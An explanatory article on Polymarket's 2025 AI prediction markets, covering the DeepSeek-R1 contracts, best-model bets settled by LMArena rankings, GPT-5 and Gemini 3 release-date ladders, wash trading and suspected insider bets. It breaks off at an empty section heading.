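# Polymarket's AI markets in 2025: DeepSeek, GPT-5, Gemini and the best-model contracts

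## How Polymarket's AI contracts work, and the DeepSeek-R1 shock of January 2025

Polymarket is a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that records every trade. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) counted 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket by more than 3.1 million accounts between November 2022 and September 2026. Most of the trading is on sport, politics and cryptocurrency prices. A smaller group of contracts on artificial intelligence developed during 2025. Traders bet on which company would lead a public ranking of AI models, when OpenAI would release GPT-5, and what AI companies would be worth. News organisations increasingly print prediction-market prices as odds, and Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, announced in January 2026 that it would print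 Polymarket's. Whether the AI prices can be read as odds depends on how the contracts work and how well past prices matched what happened.

### Shares, prices and resolution

Every Polymarket contract has two kinds of share, Yes and No. Anyone can exchange one USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar, for one share of each kind, or exchange a pair back for one USDC. Once the outcome is ruled Yes or No, a step called resolution, the winning share pays one dollar and the losing share pays nothing. A buyer who pays 30 cents for a Yes share either gains 70 cents or loses 30, so the bet breaks even on average if the event has a 30% chance. People therefore read the price of a Yes share as the traders' estimate of the event's probability.

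Fan and colleagues note that reading a price as a probability assumes that traders are neutral about risk and lose nothing by tying up money in a contract. The second assumption is weak for unlikely outcomes with distant deadlines. A trader who is sure that a 3-cent Yes share is worthless must tie up 97 cents for months to earn 3 cents, and may not bother.

Traders deal with each other through an order book. If one person offers 30 cents for Yes and another offers 70 cents for No, a program on the blockchain combines their money and creates a new pair of shares. Buying immediately usually costs a little more than the headline price. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a 2026 event, one contract showed a 66% chance while Yes shares cost 68.3 cents and No shares 37.3 cents, so a pair worth a dollar cost 105.6 cents.

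Each contract has a written rule that defines what counts as Yes and often names the source that settles it. Once the outcome is known or the deadline passes, someone proposes a result to UMA, a separate blockchain system. Anyone may dispute the proposal during a set window, and holders of UMA's token vote on any dispute.

Americans could not legally trade on Polymarket in early 2025. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, had forced it to exclude them in 2022 and approved its return to the US in November 2025. Kalshi, a rival exchange under the same regulator, was open to Americans throughout. Mousterou (2025), a language-technology researcher posting on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found it odd that traders favoured US companies on an exchange forbidden to US citizens. Polymarket's accounts are pseudonymous, so the trading record does not show where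 traders lived.

### How to score a price

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. One contract was on whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, would have the top-ranked model on 28 February 2025. The earliest price in Polyguana's *Will DeepSeek have the top AI model on February 28?*, an archive page that copies Polymarket's records, is 5 cents. The contract resolved No, so that price, read as a 5% forecast, scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. If DeepSeek had won, it would have scored (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. A forecaster with no idea who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a sound 5% forecast should still be wrong one time in twenty. An average over many contracts is better evidence.

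Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before resolution, using a cruder measure that counts a price as accurate if it is on the right side of 50 cents. But according to Fan and colleagues, 74% of the yes-or-no contracts that Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved No, so a person who knew nothing and priced every one of them at one cent would have been 74% accurate by the same measure.

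Traders could miss more than a third of the events that happen and still achieve the headline figure. Out of 100 contracts, 26 resolve Yes, and traders have about 10 on the wrong side of 50 cents. If all of those errors are events that traders thought unlikely but that happened, traders missed about 10 of the 26. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different periods.

Recall measures this directly, as the share of contracts resolving Yes that traders had priced at 50 cents or more at a given time beforehand. One week before the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, 25 contracts on a strike by various dates were still trading. Seven later resolved No, and traders had priced all of them below 50 cents. The other 18 resolved Yes, but traders had priced only 8 of them above 50 cents. Fan and colleagues then looked at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. One day before the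 first public report, traders favored the correct outcome for only 56% of them. For 51 central-bank rate decisions, whose dates are known in advance, traders favored the correct outcome every time.

Calibration is a finer test, under which about 70% of the contracts priced at 70 cents should resolve Yes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that calibration varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trade. Le converts prices into log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, and estimates the slope that best maps them onto the log-odds of the actual outcomes. A slope of 1 means that prices need no correction, and a slope above 1 means that they sit too close to 50 cents. For political contracts on Kalshi a week before resolution, the slope is 1.83. A price of 70 cents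 has log-odds of 0.85, and multiplying by 1.83 gives 1.55, or a probability of about 83%.

Kalshi's sports prices need almost no correction in the last two days, but more than a month out they are also too close to 50%. Its short-range weather prices are too extreme. Political prices on Polymarket are too close to 50%, as they are on Kalshi, with an average slope of 1.45, while the slope for both sport and cryptocurrency is 1.06. Trade size matters mainly for politics on Kalshi, where the slope is 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. On Polymarket, that gap disappears under Le's stricter tests.

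None of this carries over directly to AI, because Le puts technology launches in a residual category that holds 42.5% of Polymarket's contracts and leaves that category out of the comparison between subjects. The AI contracts need to be examined separately, and those on DeepSeek are a natural place to start because the news behind them came so suddenly.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the contracts that followed

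On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Anyone could download and modify it, and the news outlet GZERO Media attributed its importance to this openness and to its efficiency. Investors began to doubt that AI would need so many expensive chips. On Monday 27 January, shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, fell 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value. McGrath (2025) reported in *Bitcoin tumbles amid broader market jitters over Chinese AI app DeepSeek* that Bitcoin fell 7% the same day.

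At the start of January, Polymarket's traders gave Chinese companies very little chance of leading LMArena, a public ranking built from users' votes between two anonymous answers. On 3 January, Mousterou recorded their odds for the company in first place on 31 January: 83% for Google, 13% for OpenAI and 2% for "Other", which covered DeepSeek and every other company outside five named American ones. The year-end odds allowed a slightly higher chance of a Chinese company leading. *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025), a question on the play-money site Manifold, listed Polymarket's odds a week into January as 36% for Google, 33% for OpenAI, 12% for xAI and 10% for Anthropic. That left about 9% for DeepSeek, Meta and all other companies combined.

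Polymarket seems to have listed contracts about DeepSeek before Nvidia's shares crashed. A contract on a US ban covers a period starting on 22 January, and one on first place in LMArena covers a period starting on 23 January. Another, on whether Donald Trump would mention DeepSeek, starts at 11 a.m. on 27 January, ninety minutes after the New York stock market opened.

Struct, a site for browsing blockchain records, lists the trading volume and last trades of most of these contracts. The last trades show the outcome, since Yes shares end at about 0.1 cents when a contract is about to resolve No and about 99.9 cents when it is about to resolve Yes.

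| Contract | Volume | Traders | Outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek has the top model on 28 February | $703,400 | not given | No | Polyguana |
| US ban on DeepSeek before April | $547,000 | 918 | No | Struct |
| Confirmation by 28 February that DeepSeek used banned Nvidia chips | $387,000 | 1,270 | No | Struct |
| Any Chinese model first on LMArena by end of 2025 | $338,000 | 893 | No | Struct |
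| DeepSeek has the top model on 30 June | $312,000 | 2,240 | No | Struct |
| "Other" company has the top model on 31 January | $291,000 | 1,020 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek is the top free iPhone app on 31 January | $240,000 | 807 | Yes | Struct |
| DeepSeek is the top free iPhone app on 7 February | $174,000 | 436 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek disappears from the US App Store before March | $164,000 | 582 | No | Struct |
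| US ban on DeepSeek before July | $162,000 | 534 | No | Struct |
| Trump mentions DeepSeek by 31 January | $102,000 | 96 | Yes | Struct |
| DeepSeek first on LMArena before July | $90,000 | 451 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek first on LMArena before April | $88,000 | 523 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek above all OpenAI models by 31 May | $76,000 | 589 | No | Struct |
| DeepSeek above all OpenAI models by 28 February | $60,000 | 650 | No | Struct |
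| OpenAI's o3-mini above all DeepSeek models by 28 February | $50,000 | 274 | No | Struct |
| Jerome Powell says "DeepSeek" on 29 January | $47,000 | 116 | No | Struct |

Fifteen of the seventeen contracts resolved No. Someone who priced all of them at one cent would have been 88% accurate but would have missed the two that resolved Yes.

Each of the two app contracts was decided by Apple's chart at noon on a single day. DeepSeek was still the most popular free iPhone app in the United States on 31 January and had lost the place by 7 February. The wording mattered more in the contracts on a ban, which could resolve Yes only if a legally enforceable ban kept the majority of Americans from using DeepSeek's models. It would have been a mistake to read their price as the chance of a "DeepSeek ban" in some loose sense. NASA, the Navy and Congress did ban the models from their devices, but GZERO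 Media saw no effort to extend this to the public. It also covered a bill, introduced by two members of the House of Representatives, that applied only to government-owned devices. After the first deadline had passed, Tech.co's *Trump Announces Restrictions on DeepSeek, Ponders Total US Ban* reported that a general ban was still only under consideration.

Wording also mattered in the contract on Nvidia's chips, which drew more traders than either contract on a ban. It required confirmation within about a month from the US government, Nvidia or a consensus of credible reporting, and none came. In December, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report from unnamed sources that DeepSeek was developing a later model on smuggled Nvidia chips. That report would not have settled the February question even if it had come in time, because it rested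 on one outlet. Still, a No on "confirmed by 28 February" was not evidence that DeepSeek had followed the rules.

### Did traders overreact?

The best evidence comes from the contract on which company would be in first place on 28 February. Polyguana's chart opens with DeepSeek at 5 cents, or a 5% chance, on 30 January, three days after Nvidia's fall, when excitement was high. Mousterou's figure from 3 January, before R1, is a fair baseline because it was also recorded about four weeks before its contract's checking date. Traders then gave all the outside companies together a 2% chance of leading. DeepSeek's price alone was more than double that, but it was still so low that this hardly looks like panic.

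The No outcome doesn't show that the traders were wrong, because if 5% was the right probability, the contract would still resolve No nineteen times in twenty. Some rise in the contract's price was probably justified. By the end of February, DeepSeek's best model had not scored above OpenAI's best on LMArena, and no version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, had scored above DeepSeek's best. People who had bet on either happening lost their money.

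However, the price record is incomplete. Polyguana preserves only three prices for this contract: the 5 cents, 0.2 cents a day before resolution, and 0.05 cents an hour before. It could have missed a brief jump in early February. For the other contracts, Struct's most recent trades show how prices ended but don't help us judge how they started.

*Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025), a newsletter article from the end of the year, reports a far bigger jump. The odds that a Chinese model would take first place rose above 40% after R1's release and had fallen to about 2% by December. Kubinec does not name the exchange or the deadline, but the chart discussed shortly before in the article comes from Kalshi. Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?*, which the broker offered through Kalshi or a smaller exchange, ForecastEX, was priced at 3 cents, with a deadline of 1 January 2026.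 Kubinec's figures therefore most likely come from a Kalshi market with a deadline at the end of 2025, though the similarity does not prove this.

Polymarket had its own contract on a Chinese model taking first place in 2025, but Struct's record of it does not include the early prices. The 40% figure cannot be used in their place because the rules also differed. Polymarket's contract counted a tie for first place, while Robinhood's required a Chinese model to be first with no non-Chinese company tied with it.

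Kalshi's 40% does not contradict the 5% either, because it covered any Chinese company at any time in eleven months, while the 5% covered only DeepSeek on one particular day. No Chinese model took first place in 2025, and State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the field, was still saying in 2026 that no Chinese model held it. A 40% forecast for something that does not happen has a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than a coin flip but far worse than the 0.0025 for a 5% forecast. If there was an overreaction to R1, it was probably among Kalshi's traders, and it is more likely to be found in their price than in the one for 28 February.

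The seventeen contracts together drew only about $3.8 million, and that figure overstates how much money was bet on an opinion. The contract on Trump's mention had 96 traders. Among its last trades in Struct's record, one account bought about 25,000 Yes shares at 99.8 or 99.9 cents, spending roughly $25,000 to earn about $25. The purchase made up a quarter of the contract's volume, though the question was already all but settled. In the last dozen trades that Struct shows in full for the contract on DeepSeek leading LMArena before July, one account sold between one and five No shares to each of twelve other accounts. The record doesn't show whether those accounts belonged to twelve people. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied as wash trades, which add to volume but leave the traders' positions unchanged. Nobody has published such a count for the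 DeepSeek contracts, where a few hundred dollars could have made up a noticeable part of a day's trading.

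## Monthly markets on which company has the best AI model

The February contract on DeepSeek was part of Polymarket's main series of AI bets. Each month, Polymarket listed an event on which company would have the best AI model on the last day of the month, with one contract per company. A longer-running event covered the end of 2025. Polymarket used LMArena's ranking to determine which model was best and settle all of these contracts.

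### How LMArena scores models

LMArena reveals the names of the two models only after a visitor has voted on their answers, and it discards votes cast after the names appear. By September 2025 it had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

LMArena does not simply count wins, because beating a strong model should earn more than beating a weak one. Instead, as Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, explain, it fits a Bradley–Terry model. This means finding the set of scores, one per model, that makes the votes already cast as likely as possible. A tie counts as one win for each side. The chance that voters prefer model A to model B is then

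1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

In late July 2025, LMArena's leaderboard gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1463 points, OpenAI's o3 1454 and xAI's Grok 4 1432. By the formula, voters would choose Gemini over o3 51.3% of the time and over Grok 4 54.4% of the time. If Gemini and o3 met only each other, it would take about 6,000 votes for Gemini's edge of 1.3 percentage points over an even split to reach twice its standard error. LMArena's rank column allows for this uncertainty, and it listed the two models as joint first. Polymarket settled its contracts by score rather than rank, so a lead that could easily be due to chance decided which bets paid out.

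Voters also tend to favour answers that are long or full of headings, bold text and lists. Style control, an optional setting, corrects for this by adding the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the equation that predicts the vote. A model's score then reflects only what those differences don't explain.

### The rule and its two traps

Accrue's archive page *Which company has best AI model end of August?* copies Polymarket's full rule for the contract. The winner was the company that owned the model with the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on 31 August, with style control off. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically won. If the leaderboard was down at noon, the contract stayed open until the leaderboard came back. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* and *Which company has best AI model end of November?*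 use the same wording.

Suppose that, with style control off, Google's best model scores 1460 and OpenAI's scores 1455, so Google wins. If ten of Google's points come from longer, more heavily formatted answers, then turning style control on lowers its score to 1450, and OpenAI wins with the same votes. Ties at the top are quite possible because LMArena shows scores as whole numbers. Ties are broken alphabetically, so Google would win one against OpenAI, and xAI would have lost one to any of its main rivals.

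Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* treated ties differently. A company qualified for a Yes if it tied for the top score at any time before the end of 2025. Two "first place" contracts on the same company could therefore resolve differently.

Separate contracts with style control on had appeared by September 2025. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* was a tiny event. Its December counterpart, *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, was about eight times as large, and the rule now described style control on as the leaderboard's default setting.

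### The months of 2025

The table covers the months with a recorded price or result. Most volumes come from Accrue. The February figures come from Polyguana, the January price from Mousterou, and the year-end total from PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* A blank cell means none of these sources has the figure.

| Event | Winner | Favourite about a month before | Favourite about a week before | Volume |
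|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | | Google, 83% | | |
| February | xAI | | | about $2.0 million on two contracts |
| July | Google | Google, about 60% | Google, about 98% | |
| August | Google | | | $7.5 million |
| September, style control on | Google | | | $302,000 |
| October | Google | | | $4.7 million |
| November | Google | | | $7.5 million |
| December, style control on | Google | | | $2.4 million |
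| Year-end event | Google | | | $31.1 million |

Three prices are far too few to test calibration. The run of Google wins does show that anyone who backed the current leader did well in the second half of the year. It was harder to predict when a new model would take the lead, and the February, July and August markets all depended on that.

**February.** xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February and took first place in time for the check on 28 February. Polyguana records $1.3 million of trading on the xAI contract but no prices for it. Traders had not expected xAI to lead as soon as January, and Mousterou recorded a 1% chance for Grok on 3 January. But they knew a new model was coming, and *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* linked xAI's 12% chance in the year-end event to the anticipated Grok 3. Any surprise was therefore about how soon the model arrived and how well it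 scored.

**July.** xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. The company's price on Polymarket had hovered near 15%, rose briefly above 20% and then fell below 1% once the LMArena votes came in. Google was the favourite throughout. It opened at around 60% in early June, slipped a little, climbed steeply in the middle of July and stood at about 98% near the end. OpenAI drifted down from about 25% to 2%. Grok 4 had done well on science and mathematics tests, so a person who took "best AI model" in its ordinary sense could have thought xAI a bargain at 15 cents, but LMArena's voters preferred Gemini.

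**August.** OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the average prices some traders paid. One paid 26.8 cents for No shares, so at some point No cost that much or less, which put OpenAI's chance at about 73% or higher. Another paid 16.2 cents for Yes. OpenAI was therefore a strong favourite at one point in the contract and a long shot at another, and Yes shares ended at zero. The purchases are undated, so they do not show the price just before the launch or how quickly it fell afterwards.

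A trade on Kalshi helps to explain the fall. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes how Foster McCoy, a day trader, noticed in early August that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. He bet $4,500 that Gemini would be the month's best AI. Other traders came to agree with him, and within a few hours he cashed out with a $10,000 profit.

Style control may have caused the mistake. If it was already on by default in August, visitors to the leaderboard saw different scores from the ones Polymarket's rule used. That would explain only why traders were wrong on launch day. Whether the rule decided the result depends on which company led with style control on at noon on 31 August, which the contract's record does not include. Google won a month later with style control on, so it may well have won August under either setting.

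### The year-end contract

In the first week of January 2025, Google and OpenAI were nearly tied in the year-end market, at 36% and 33%. At about the same time, Google stood at 83% in the contract for the end of January. The two prices are consistent because a leader usually keeps its lead for four weeks, but over twelve months every serious competitor would release at least one new model.

Polymarket's prices for the months in between are missing from these records, but Kubinec describes the equivalent market on Kalshi. OpenAI was the favourite when that market opened in November 2024. Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March, ahead of OpenAI and Google, and then fell behind Gemini. Google gained slowly through the rest of the year and jumped above 91% soon after it released Gemini 3. Polymarket's prices may have moved in a similar way.

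When PolymarketScan recorded the Polymarket event, Google's Yes shares cost 99.9 cents. Google won that contract and a companion contract listed in Accrue's *Will OpenAI have the second best AI model*, so it evidently owned the two highest-scoring models. The January price of 36% has a Brier score of 0.41 on the Google contract, which is better than the 0.56 from giving 25% to each of the four companies with a real chance. A flat 50% would have scored 0.25, but it is not a sensible forecast with four contenders.

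### Why Microsoft drew the most volume

Traders exchanged $31.1 million in the year-end event. Microsoft accounted for $8.7 million of that, or 28%, more than twice Google's $4.2 million. Tencent, a Chinese technology company with no better prospects than Microsoft, drew $4.1 million. The monthly events had the same oddity. In October, Microsoft was the most traded company, with $1.1 million against Google's $417,000. In November, it was Mistral, a French AI company, with $2.7 million against Google's $833,000.

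Part of the answer is that Polymarket reports the number of shares traded as if it were a dollar amount, as Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*. A share that trades for a tenth of a cent adds as much to the total as one that trades for 99 cents. The archives use the same convention. Accrue lists $119.7 million of trading on whether the United States would ban TikTok before May 2025, while Sirolly and colleagues count 119.7 million shares in that contract, worth $89.7 million.

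*Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (Slivkoff, 2025) analyzes a trade that shows how large the gap can be when a price is near zero. Someone sold 10,000 Yes shares at 0.9 cents each and received $90. Polymarket's method counts this as $10,000. A buyer paid $28.41 for about 3,157 of the shares. The exchange matched the other 6,843 with No shares that another person was selling, cancelled the pairs and paid out a dollar for each pair. The Yes seller got $61.59 of that money and the No seller got $6,781.39. Including the buyer's $28.41, the side opposite the Yes seller therefore traded about $6,810, compared with the Yes seller's $90.

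Slivkoff mainly criticizes outside dashboards that add both sides and report twice the true volume. He works for Paradigm, an investor in Kalshi, but anyone can check his arithmetic against the public ledger. The match on the TikTok contract indicates that Accrue's totals are not doubled.

At any realistic prices, much more money was at stake in Yes shares on Google than in Yes shares on Microsoft. For illustration, all 8.7 million Microsoft shares would have cost about $78,000 at 0.9 cents each, while the 4.2 million Google shares would have cost $2.1 million at an average of 50 cents.

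Counting shares makes the total misleading, but it does not explain why people traded so many Microsoft shares. Some had ordinary reasons. Buying 100,000 No shares on Microsoft at 99.5 cents ties up $99,500 for a nearly safe gain of $500. Other traders wait until the Yes prices across an event add up to less than a dollar, then buy one share in every company, even those with almost no chance of winning, because one of them must pay out. This second strategy would spread trading evenly over the contracts, so it does not explain why Microsoft drew almost five times as much as Meta.

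Wash trading is another possible explanation. Polymarket charged no fees and did not check identities, so one person could run thousands of accounts. Many users expected it to give away a new digital token and reward the most active accounts. The best way to reach a high share count at little cost is to trade very cheap shares back and forth. In one contract, on a Romanian presidential candidate, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for only $2.6 million, and Sirolly and colleagues classify 98.5% of the volume as likely wash trading.

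The method first scores each account on how consistently it closes its positions before a contract resolves. Many honest traders also do this, so the algorithm then updates each score to the average of its starting value and the scores of the accounts on the other side of its trades, and repeats this until the scores stabilize. Accounts that close their positions early and trade almost only with accounts that do the same end up with scores near 1. The method treats a trade as suspect when both accounts score above a threshold chosen for that contract.

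The method flags about 24% of all shares traded from November 2022 to 12 October 2025. The proportion was 45% in sport, 17% in elections, 12% in politics and 3% in cryptocurrency, with no separate figure for AI. Flagged trading peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, stayed high until late April 2025, fell below 5% over the summer and was back at about 20% in early October. There is no list of proven wash trades to check these results against. As a partial test, Sirolly and colleagues traced 1,028 accounts linked by direct transfers of money, and the algorithm flagged 99.9% of the trading within that group. A Polymarket representative told Fortune (2025) in November that the company was reviewing the study.

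For the year-end event, the evidence firmly supports only the first explanation. The total counts shares at face value, which exaggerates the long shots. Wash trading would fit the pattern, particularly the shift in the heaviest trading from Microsoft one month to Mistral the next. But the same study found some suspect trading in fewer than 10% of contracts, and its data stop eleven weeks before the end of the year. Its list of the fifty largest contracts includes none on AI, but this doesn't show that AI contracts were free of wash trading, because the smallest of the fifty had nearly eight times as many shares as the Microsoft contract. The trades are on a public ledger, so a researcher could settle the question by applying the study's method to this event.

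### What the contracts measure, and whether someone could rig them

A winning contract means that, as of noon on one day, LMArena's visitors had on balance preferred one company's best model, with no correction for length or formatting. That preference is easy to check, but it is a narrower measure than the word "best" suggests. The prices are therefore weak evidence of which company's models are strongest at research or programming, or which company has the strongest unreleased models.

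The result also depends on votes from anonymous members of the public. In January 2025 Mousterou asked whether LMArena's policies allowed a betting market to use its ranking. Min and colleagues examined how easily a dishonest voter could change the ranking. Voting only for one favoured model is slow, because that model appears in about 1% of comparisons, and gaining a single place could take more than 10,000 votes. However, LMArena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models slightly shifts the scores of others. By exploiting this, Min and colleagues could raise a model's rank with hundreds of votes.

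The researchers tested this in a simulation built on 1.7 million past votes, not on the live site. In their main demonstration, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, rose 15 places in a part of the table far from the top. This does not show that a few hundred votes would change which model is first, which is the result Polymarket traders bet on. However, a single point can decide a contract, and a trader with a large position might need to shift the scores only slightly and only until noon.

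Min and colleagues told LMArena about the problem in September 2024. The site already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it threw out votes when an answer revealed which model had written it. Limits on daily votes from one internet address would stop the slow method but do less against the faster one. They concluded that LMArena needed stronger protection. Their work shows that an attack is possible, but neither it nor the wash-trading study contains a case of someone rigging LMArena's votes to win a bet.

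## Release-date markets for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and their rivals

Bets on the best model often depended on whether a company would release its next model in time. Polymarket also let people bet directly on release dates. A launch date is easier to check than a model's quality, but the company's employees may know it weeks before anyone else. By the end of 2025, observers suspected several accounts of using such knowledge to bet.

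### What counted as a release

The GPT-5 contracts shared one rule, which Struct copies in full. OpenAI had to make the model available to the general public by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the deadline date, and had to announce the release publicly. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join counted, but a closed beta or other private access did not.

The model also had to be called GPT-5 or be a recognised successor to GPT-4, as GPT-4 was to GPT-3. "ChatGPT-5o" would have qualified, but GPT-4.5 did not. The Gemini 3 contracts had the same structure and excluded Gemini 2.5. Their rule referred to "Gemini 3.0" but accepted any recognised successor to Gemini 2.0, so it did not matter that Google left out the ".0".

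### How to read a deadline ladder

Polymarket usually listed contracts with several deadlines for the same release. A model that is out by 15 December is also out by 31 December, so the later contract should never be cheaper than the earlier one. The difference in price between two consecutive deadlines is the chance traders give to a release between them.

On 28 November, market prices put the chance of a release of Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper version of Gemini 3, at 1% by 30 November, 9% by 15 December and 91% by 31 December, according to ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025).

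| Release window | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 November | 1 | 1% |
| 1–15 December | 9 − 1 | 8% |
| 16–31 December | 91 − 9 | 82% |
| Later or never | 100 − 91 | 9% |

Google released Flash on 17 December, in the window that traders considered by far the most likely. Someone who saw only the 91% chance of a release in 2025 might have expected it any day.

### GPT-5

Betting on GPT-5 began small, with the contract on a release by 31 May drawing only $27,900, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-5 be released by May 31?*, another archive of Polymarket's records. By the summer, the set of GPT-5 release-date contracts had millions of dollars in trading volume.

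| Deadline for GPT-5 | Volume | Traders | Outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | $27,900 | not given | No | Orrery |
| 31 July | about $2 million | 2,508 | No | Struct |
| 5 August | $872,000 | 880 | No | Struct |
| 10 August | about $3 million | 1,481 | Yes | Struct |
| 31 August | about $1 million | 1,260 | Yes | Struct |

Goldman reported that the launch took longer than many in the industry had expected. The archives have no prices from the spring, so it is unclear whether traders had also been too optimistic.

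Early in the week of 4 August, the price of a contract on GPT-5's release by Sunday 10 August reached about 75 cents. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025) attributes the rise to press leaks, comments on X by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his appearance on Theo Von's podcast. By Wednesday, Altman was briefing journalists on the model, and OpenAI released it on Thursday 7 August. The 75% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.06, which is good, but traders made it only days ahead and with plenty of public hints.

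Traders who bought Yes shares in the 5 August contract lost their whole stake, even if they had correctly expected GPT-5 to launch that week, because it came out two days after the deadline. OpenAI released a free open-source model earlier that week, but it did not count because it was not GPT-5.

The same article gives a 74% chance that OpenAI would release a web browser in 2025, and OpenAI launched one, Atlas, in October. Two correct forecasts of about 75% are too few to test calibration. If both probabilities were right and the events were independent, both would happen 56% of the time.

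### Gemini 3

Traders who bet on an early Gemini 3 release also lost money. The contracts for 31 August and 15 October, which had $200,000 and $879,000 of volume in Struct's record, both resolved No. The contract for 30 November drew about $6 million from 3,568 traders and resolved Yes after Google released the model on 18 November.

Traders could also bet on the exact release day in a separate event. Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?* lists one contract for each day from 13 to 29 November and another for 30 November or later. Together the contracts drew $13.5 million in volume, including $9.3 million on the contract for 18 November. These totals, like Polymarket's other volume figures, count each share as a dollar.

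Shortly before the launch, traders put the chance of 18 November at about 65%. This estimate is Accrue's final price of 100 cents minus the "+35.4¢" change shown beside it. The archive does not label the period of that change, but it was most likely the last day of trading. The same subtraction gives about 16 cents for 19 November, 8 cents for 20 November and 6 cents for 30 November or later. At any one moment, the prices of all the dates still possible should add up to about a dollar. The contracts from 18 November onwards add up to about 103 cents, so these figures probably come from a single time just before the launch.

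A 65% forecast for one particular day is impressive, because thirteen outcomes were still possible and treating them as equally likely would have given the right one 8%. But it does not show that traders could have named the day a month earlier, and those who bet on August or mid-October were wrong.

### Whether and when

A ladder contains two forecasts, one of whether the event will happen by the last deadline and one of when it will happen if it does. Fan and colleagues separated the two in 338 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. In the Flash ladder, the chance of a release by the end of the year was 91%, and the chance of a release between 15 December and the end of the year was 82%. So if Flash did come out by the end of the year, the chance that it would come out after 15 December was 82/91, or 90%.

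Fan and colleagues compare the traders' forecasts of whether and when an event will happen with simpler forecasts, and measure the improvement in bits. A gain of one bit means the traders gave twice as much probability to what happened as the simpler forecast did. For whether, the simpler forecast is how often similar events happen. For when, it keeps the traders' overall probability but assumes the event is equally likely to occur on each remaining day, if it has not happened already.

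On an average day, the prices in a ladder carried 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so timing made up about one eighth of the total. The timing figure is uncertain because the ladders cover only 45 separate storylines, and its range of plausible values includes zero. Almost all of the timing information came on days when traders already gave the event at least an even chance. One day before an event, the date implied by the prices was typically still more than two weeks too late.

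The same method gives a very different result for the Flash ladder. With an equal chance on each remaining day, the second half of December would have had a probability of about 20%. Traders gave it 82%, four times as much, which is a gain of about 2 bits, compared with an average of 0.11 bits for conflicts that did happen. This is one ladder on one day, and it made the news because the betting on it looked suspicious, so it probably overstates how informative release markets are overall.

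Launches are still probably easier to time than conflicts. A company chooses its launch date in advance, and employees, business partners and journalists may all know it, and some leave hints. Fan and colleagues found a similar contrast within geopolitics. One day before the first report, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, which people have to arrange, but 32 cents for military strikes. Their perfect result for central-bank decisions is less relevant, because traders only had to predict what the bank would decide, not when.

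The finding may carry over better to forecasts made months ahead, because a company can delay a model that performs badly and its own staff may not know the date yet. Nobody has published the same calculation for a large set of AI ladders. Until someone does, the safest reading of a high price months before a deadline is that a release is likely by then, though the price gives little information about which week it will happen.

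### Suspected insiders

Employees who know a launch date can make money by trading on it. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on information leaks in prediction markets, notes that someone with private knowledge of timing would naturally buy cheap Yes shares on a deadline contract shortly before the event. People had already speculated that insiders were behind large purchases of GPT-5 shares by new accounts.

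The Flash ladder attracted more specific suspicions. ChainCatcher described an account that had bet $14,000 on No for the two earlier deadlines and Yes for 31 December, so all its bets would win only if Google released Flash in the second half of the month. Its only previous bet, on another Gemini release, had won. A second account, with no trading history, had bet $17,810 on the same window. A third held more than $50,000 in the market, although its last five positions had averaged less than $50.

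This evidence is circumstantial. Anyone could have seen from the ladder on 28 November that traders favoured the same window. However, the first account was already up by more than 40%, so it had bought before prices reached that level. One would expect large, precise bets from nearly new accounts if the bettors were insiders, but also if they were confident gamblers, and news reports rarely cover gamblers who guess wrong.

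Bets on GPT-5.2's release raised the same question two weeks later. A handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December, and it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025). These profits are small, and they do not by themselves show where the traders got their information.

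### AlphaRaccoon and the charges against a Google engineer

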